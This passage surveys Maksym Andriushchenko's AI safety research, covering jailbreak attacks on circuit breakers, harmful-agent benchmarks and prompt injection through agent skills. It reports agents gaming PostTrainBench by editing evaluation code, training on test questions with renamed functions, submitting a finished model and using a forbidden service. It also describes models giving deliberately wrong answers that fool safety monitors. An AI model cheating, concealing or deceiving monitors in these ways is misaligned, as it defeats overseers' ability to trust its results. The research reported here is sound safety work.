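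A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) strengthened one of the original attacks in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raising its success rate from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had similarly used stronger attacks to expose weaknesses in logit pairing in 2018.

The attack needs access to a model's internals, so Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong against models that companies keep on their own servers and relevant mainly to models anyone can download. It also broke three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. But they mention other outside tests in which handwritten jailbreaks, which don't need access to a model's internals, had also worked. Circuit breakers made many attacks harder, but the first evaluation overstated how robust the models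 were.

### AgentHarm

A chatbot that complies with a harmful request produces text, but an agent can also act on the request if it is competent enough to carry out several steps. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested both whether agents would comply with such requests and whether they could carry out the steps. Andriushchenko led the work with Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

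The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Variants with fewer details or an added hint bring the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight tools, often in a fixed order. The team kept 30% of the tasks private so that developers could not train on them. It also wrote a harmless version of each task to measure what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

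The tools are simulated, so an agent can "send" an email or search a made-up dark web, but nothing leaves the program. The score comes mostly from fixed checks. In a task about ordering a fake passport, for example, the program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. Agents can earn partial credit for completing some of the steps.

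The table shows results for direct requests and for a jailbreak that Andriushchenko and his co-authors had developed for chatbots and changed only slightly.

| Model | Harm score, direct | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, direct | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
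| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Mistral Large 2 rarely refused openly malicious requests, even without a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused only about half of them, which may mean that training models to refuse in conversations does not fully carry over to agents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained capable after this jailbreak, whereas some jailbreaks degrade a model so much that its answers become useless. It scored 81.9% on the tasks it did not refuse, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions.

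Instructing the agent in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests lowered GPT-4o's harm score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude's from 68.7% to 29.4%, but Mistral's only from 80.5% to 79.5%. The team had not adapted the jailbreak to this instruction, so an attacker who did might do better.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as proxies for harm. The tasks use imitation tools, which makes them easier than real crimes. A high score shows that an agent will pursue a malicious goal through several steps, but not that it could succeed outside the test. The tasks are in English only, the user sends only one message, and the fixed checks can miss an unusual but correct solution. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks in general for relying on refusal rates or simulated tools, and instead gives agents direct control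 of a computer.

### OS-Harm and newer agents

OS-Harm, which Andriushchenko co-authored with researchers from EPFL and Carnegie Mellon University in 2025, also lets agents operate a computer. It builds on OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday desktop tasks inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. The team modified tasks such as coding, managing email and browsing the web so that each involves a risk.

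AgentHarm covers only users with bad intentions. Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* describes three kinds of harm in OS-Harm:

- misuse, where the user asks for something harmful
- prompt injection through material on the computer
- misalignment, where the agent pursues goals that nobody gave it

An action counts as harmful if it breaks typical usage policies or endangers security, privacy or data integrity. A language model judges what the agent did, which works for many kinds of task without a separate program for each. However, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* that such judges can be biased or lack the details of a particular task.

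Later researchers mainly criticised OS-Harm for making danger too easy to spot. *OSGuard* (2026) argues that many tasks in OS-Harm and similar benchmarks state the harmful goal or the attack openly. According to *SEAM* (2026), even the tasks with innocent instructions put the harm in one recognisable element. *SEAM*'s own tasks involve everyday dangers, such as allergies and drug interactions, and hide the hazard in a combination of two separately harmless facts.

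Ding and colleagues wrote 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is innocent and the danger appears only as the agent works, for example when a document it was told to forward contains passwords. They ran each task three times and counted it as failed if any run ended in harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on nearly half. Most other agents, including all the open ones, failed on more than 90%. Across six agents, the failure rate was on average 3.8 times as high as on OS-Harm. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of harm, so this ratio is only a rough guide to difficulty, and *SEAM* avoids such comparisons for that reason.

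When the team rewrote the same tasks with openly malicious instructions, agents failed much less often. Safety training seems to work mainly in the first few steps and rarely later, which resembles the weakness in chatbots that circuit breakers were meant to fix. Splitting the work among several agents raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate to 92.7%, because each agent saw only a harmless-looking part of the task.

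Newer chatbots also differ widely in how they respond to openly harmful requests. In February 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI published tests of whether models would try to persuade people on extreme topics, such as radicalisation. FAR.AI's page on its researcher, *Kellin Pelrine*, reports near-zero compliance for the latest GPT and Claude models, an improvement on earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without a jailbreak.

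### Use by AI developers

The Foresight Institute's first-person profile, *Maksym Andriushchenko*, mentions red-teaming of OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also lists DeepMind, Meta, xAI and "Anthropic / UK AI Safety Institute" as users of benchmarks he co-authored. An earlier version, on Schmidt Sciences' site under the same title, does not list Meta among these users.

These are Andriushchenko's own statements, and he does not specify which benchmark each organisation used or for which model. Because he lists Anthropic and the institute together, it is also unclear whether Anthropic ran the tests itself. Chao and colleagues give more detail about Google. They report that the developers of Gemini 1.5 used JailbreakBench's set of requests within two months of the benchmark's release, citing Google's technical report on the model.

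## The Tübingen research group and public views on AI (since September 2025)

Andriushchenko started in Tübingen on 1 September 2025. He is a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an independent group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and a member of the Tübingen AI Center. A month later, Sahar Abdelnabi joined the same institutes to lead a group on cooperation between AI agents. According to the Tübingen AI Center, one of Abdelnabi's papers was the first to identify prompt injection through material a model reads.

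### The group and its funding

The group's main aim, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* page, is to find technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, especially agents. The group also wants to evaluate models rigorously, tell the public what the models can do, and understand how they generalize from their training data. Generalization was also a theme of Andriushchenko's thesis.

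In 2026 Andriushchenko's website listed 15 group members: six PhD students, five research interns and four master's students. He co-supervises three of the PhD students with Abdelnabi, Jonas Geiping and Matthias Bethge, who also work in Tübingen. He tells applicants on the website that the group does not aim for a certain number of conference papers. Software, benchmarks, blog posts and even social media posts count too, if other researchers or the public can use them.

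In the summer semester of 2026, Andriushchenko, Abdelnabi and Geiping taught a new AI safety course at the University of Tübingen and put all the materials online. Andriushchenko also mentors at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced ones. He looks for people who have completed a safety-related project as first author, offers them one to two hours of individual meetings a week, and prefers to set the overall direction himself.

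Two philanthropic funders support his research. Coefficient Giving gave him $1,000,000 for his work on AI safety, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). It had supported his PhD as Open Philanthropy, before changing its name in November 2025. Schmidt Sciences supports him through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. In October 2026 it also chose him as one of 22 Early Career Fellows in its AI2050 programme, for a project on measuring the capabilities and risks of AI. ELLIS reported that Abdelnabi received the same fellowship.

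### PostTrainBench

In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do part of an AI researcher's job, whereas AgentHarm and OS-Harm had measured whether agents do harmful things. Ben Rank and Hardik Bhatnagar, two of the group's PhD students, led the work, which the machine learning conference ICML accepted as a poster.

The agent receives a small base model (a language model before post-training) and must improve its score on one test. It has internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor. It gets no starter code, training data or advice on method. It may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation software or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the original base model's score.

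With four base models and seven tests, there are 28 tasks. The overall score gives each test a weight of

w = 1 / (official score − base score),

rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The official score is the average of the versions that the models' own developers post-trained. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the gap between the two scores is 27.5 points. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, it is 83.5. A point gained on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as one on BFCL.

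The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the study. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four base models. The third column is for base models given a few worked examples in the prompt but no further training.

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
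| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the base models' average, but a few examples in the prompt are enough to achieve much of that gain. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and the examples raise their average to 18.1%. The agent scored 5.1 points higher than that. Function calling alone added about 5.5 points to the agent's lead, so on the other six tests combined the agent did slightly worse than a prompt with examples.

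In one run, the agent Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters that initially scored 0% on HumanEval. Claude collected about 203,000 training examples, but training on them timed out after almost six hours. It then cut the set to 20,000 examples, added a missing file that the model needed to load, and reached 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3% after 9 hours and 20 minutes, at a cost of $4.62 for Claude usage.

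Nearly all the training was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and they always used it as a second step. Many agents stopped long before their ten hours ended. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing formats. Matching the official models would probably take reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models, or new methods.

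Agents beat the official versions in three cases. The clearest was on BFCL, a function-calling test, where the Gemma model trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89% and Google's own version scored 67%. Google had trained a general assistant, while the agent could train for one test at the expense of other abilities. The same agent also trained on BFCL's test questions in many of its other runs, apparently because they were labelled as training data in the dataset. The language model used to check for cheating should have caught this, but it can make mistakes.

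### Agents that broke the rules

In early trials, one agent changed the evaluation software to raise its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. The team then made the rules more explicit, but in a later audit of newly added agents it still found 23 cases of training on test material. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. In one case it copied the test problems and changed only the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model and explained why in a code comment.

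About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service. Around the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was by then no longer in the text the agent could see. If so, this problem needs a different remedy from the renamed functions, which look more like concealment.

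The audit established that agents broke explicit rules without anyone trying to provoke them. It provides only weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The highest-scoring agent did break the rules most often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations, while Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% and cheated in the widest variety of ways.

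### Progress since March 2026

Scores rose quickly even before the paper appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about half a year later. The research organisation Epoch AI follows the public leaderboard on its *PostTrainBench* page.

By November 2026 other researchers were building systems specifically for the benchmark's task. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that improved results by giving the agent's work more structure. One organises the search for training data and records what has worked. Another divides the job into fixed stages for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compared such systems with newer general agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under the original limits of ten hours and one processor.

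### Skill-Inject and the reliability of safety tests

Users can extend an agent with skills, which are folders of instructions and programs for a particular kind of work. Other people usually write these skills, and few users read them closely. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) measured how often agents follow malicious instructions added to a skill. Many defences against prompt injection try to stop agents from obeying any instructions they find in emails or web pages. That does not work for skills, because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them.

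The benchmark has 202 combinations of an injected instruction and an ordinary task, spread over 23 skills. In 76 of them, the instruction is plainly harmful and no agent should follow it. In the other 126, whether it is harmful depends on what the user's organisation allows.

The table gives rates for the plainly harmful instructions. The last column is the share of instructions that succeeded at least once in five attempts under varied conditions. It covers a smaller set, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

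| Model | Followed in a single attempt | Followed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, followed the fewest instructions in a single attempt, so larger models are not necessarily safer. Without guidance, the share of ambiguous instructions that models followed ranged from 41.0% for Haiku to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

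The team then added a rule to the system prompt that either forbade or expressly allowed the action. Averaged over three models, agents carried out 46.8% of the instructions without a rule and 26.1% when a rule forbade them. When a rule allowed them, the rate was 43.1%, although it should have risen. The agents became somewhat more cautious but not much better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones. Language models that screened skills before installation had a similar weakness. They caught most of the tampered skills and passed 88–99% of the clean ones, but most of the models also rejected instructions that the organisation had approved.

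Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models and simple filters will not solve the problem. They recommend that agents treat skills as untrusted, give each skill only the access it needs, and check for permission before actions that affect the outside world. They used fairly simple attacks on a limited set of tasks, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

The group has also questioned whether safety tests measure what they seem to. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, including Andriushchenko, found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong. These answers fooled every monitor they tested that read only the answer, so jailbreak benchmarks can count a harmless answer as a successful attack. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal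 activity did detect the deception.

Another paper from the same collaboration compared more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. Attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker, so human red-teamers may find fewer weaknesses in future models even if the weaknesses remain. The group has also shown that coding agents can automate part of the search for new attacks.

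### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a summary of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, without making policy recommendations. The British government commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

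Andriushchenko was one of three chapter leads for the International AI Safety Report 2026 and was responsible for the chapters on current and future capabilities, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report concluded that AI systems had kept improving since the first edition, especially in mathematics, programming and acting autonomously, and that the new capabilities bring new risks. It attributed the improvement to large-scale training on data and increasingly to post-training, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. These are the report's joint conclusions, and Andriushchenko has given his own opinions elsewhere.

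### Public views, from 2025 to 2026

On 5 September 2025, four days after taking up the post, Andriushchenko ended a talk with remarks he labelled "a bit opinionated" on his slides. The first was that "AGI (whatever that means) is coming and we are underprepared". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He named continual learning after training, memory, and vision as the three remaining roadblocks. He also listed political questions, including who will design AGI, what values it will have, and who will control the supply of the processors it needs. The list also covered job losses, taxes on agents, possible rights for agents, and the danger of regulating too much or too little.

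The forecast has no date or definition, so it cannot be proved wrong. If the roadblocks take decades to overcome, rules that governments write now may fit the eventual technology badly. But much of the talk concerned risks that did not depend on AGI. According to the talk, safeguards were easy to get around in chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, and companies had begun connecting such models to browsers, files and financial information.

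According to the 2026 version of his website, Andriushchenko's group is "only interested" in methods that are general and "scale with intelligence and compute". In support, he cites *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods that make use of more computation win in the long run.

Some of Andriushchenko's own results seem to count against this view. The 2023 scaling study found that extra computation alone does little to make image classifiers more robust, and Skill-Inject concludes that larger models will not solve prompt injection. But both results concern existing methods, and can be read as a reason to look for others that benefit more from computation. A harder problem is that a university group can rarely test a method at the scale of a large company. PostTrainBench partly avoids this by using small models and one processor, but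 that makes it less like the work of a real AI laboratory.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI models and datasets, during an evaluation, according to an OpenAI disclosure reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The incident resembled what the Tübingen group had seen in its own tests. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked, rather than gone rogue. Andriushchenko gave a statement on the incident on 23 July (Science Media Center Germany, *Maksym Andriushchenko, Ph.D*).

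By November 2026, his MATS page listed "risks from automating AI research" as his first priority, followed by bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The page also listed automating safety research, privacy, measuring what agents can do over long tasks, new alignment methods and the science of post-training. An undated version of the page has the same first priority but does not mention the bottlenecks. The research agenda in the September 2025 talk covered the alignment of agents and emerging risks in general, but did not single out the automation of AI research.

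Researchers disagree about whether this risk is close. Owen (2026) of Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. PostTrainBench supports that conclusion as of March 2026, since agents fell well short of the official models and mostly used standard methods. Rank and colleagues reply that the gap was closing fast, and that agents that could automate only part of the work could still speed up progress in narrow areas.

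Another objection is that measuring this ability may help create it. The systems that followed PostTrainBench were designed to score higher on it, and RSI-Dojo goes further by generating practice tasks that a model can use to learn post-training. The argument for publishing the benchmark anyway is that people outside the large companies also need to know how far automation has come. Rank and colleagues propose adding tests of whether an agent would evade oversight or build a backdoor into the model it is training.
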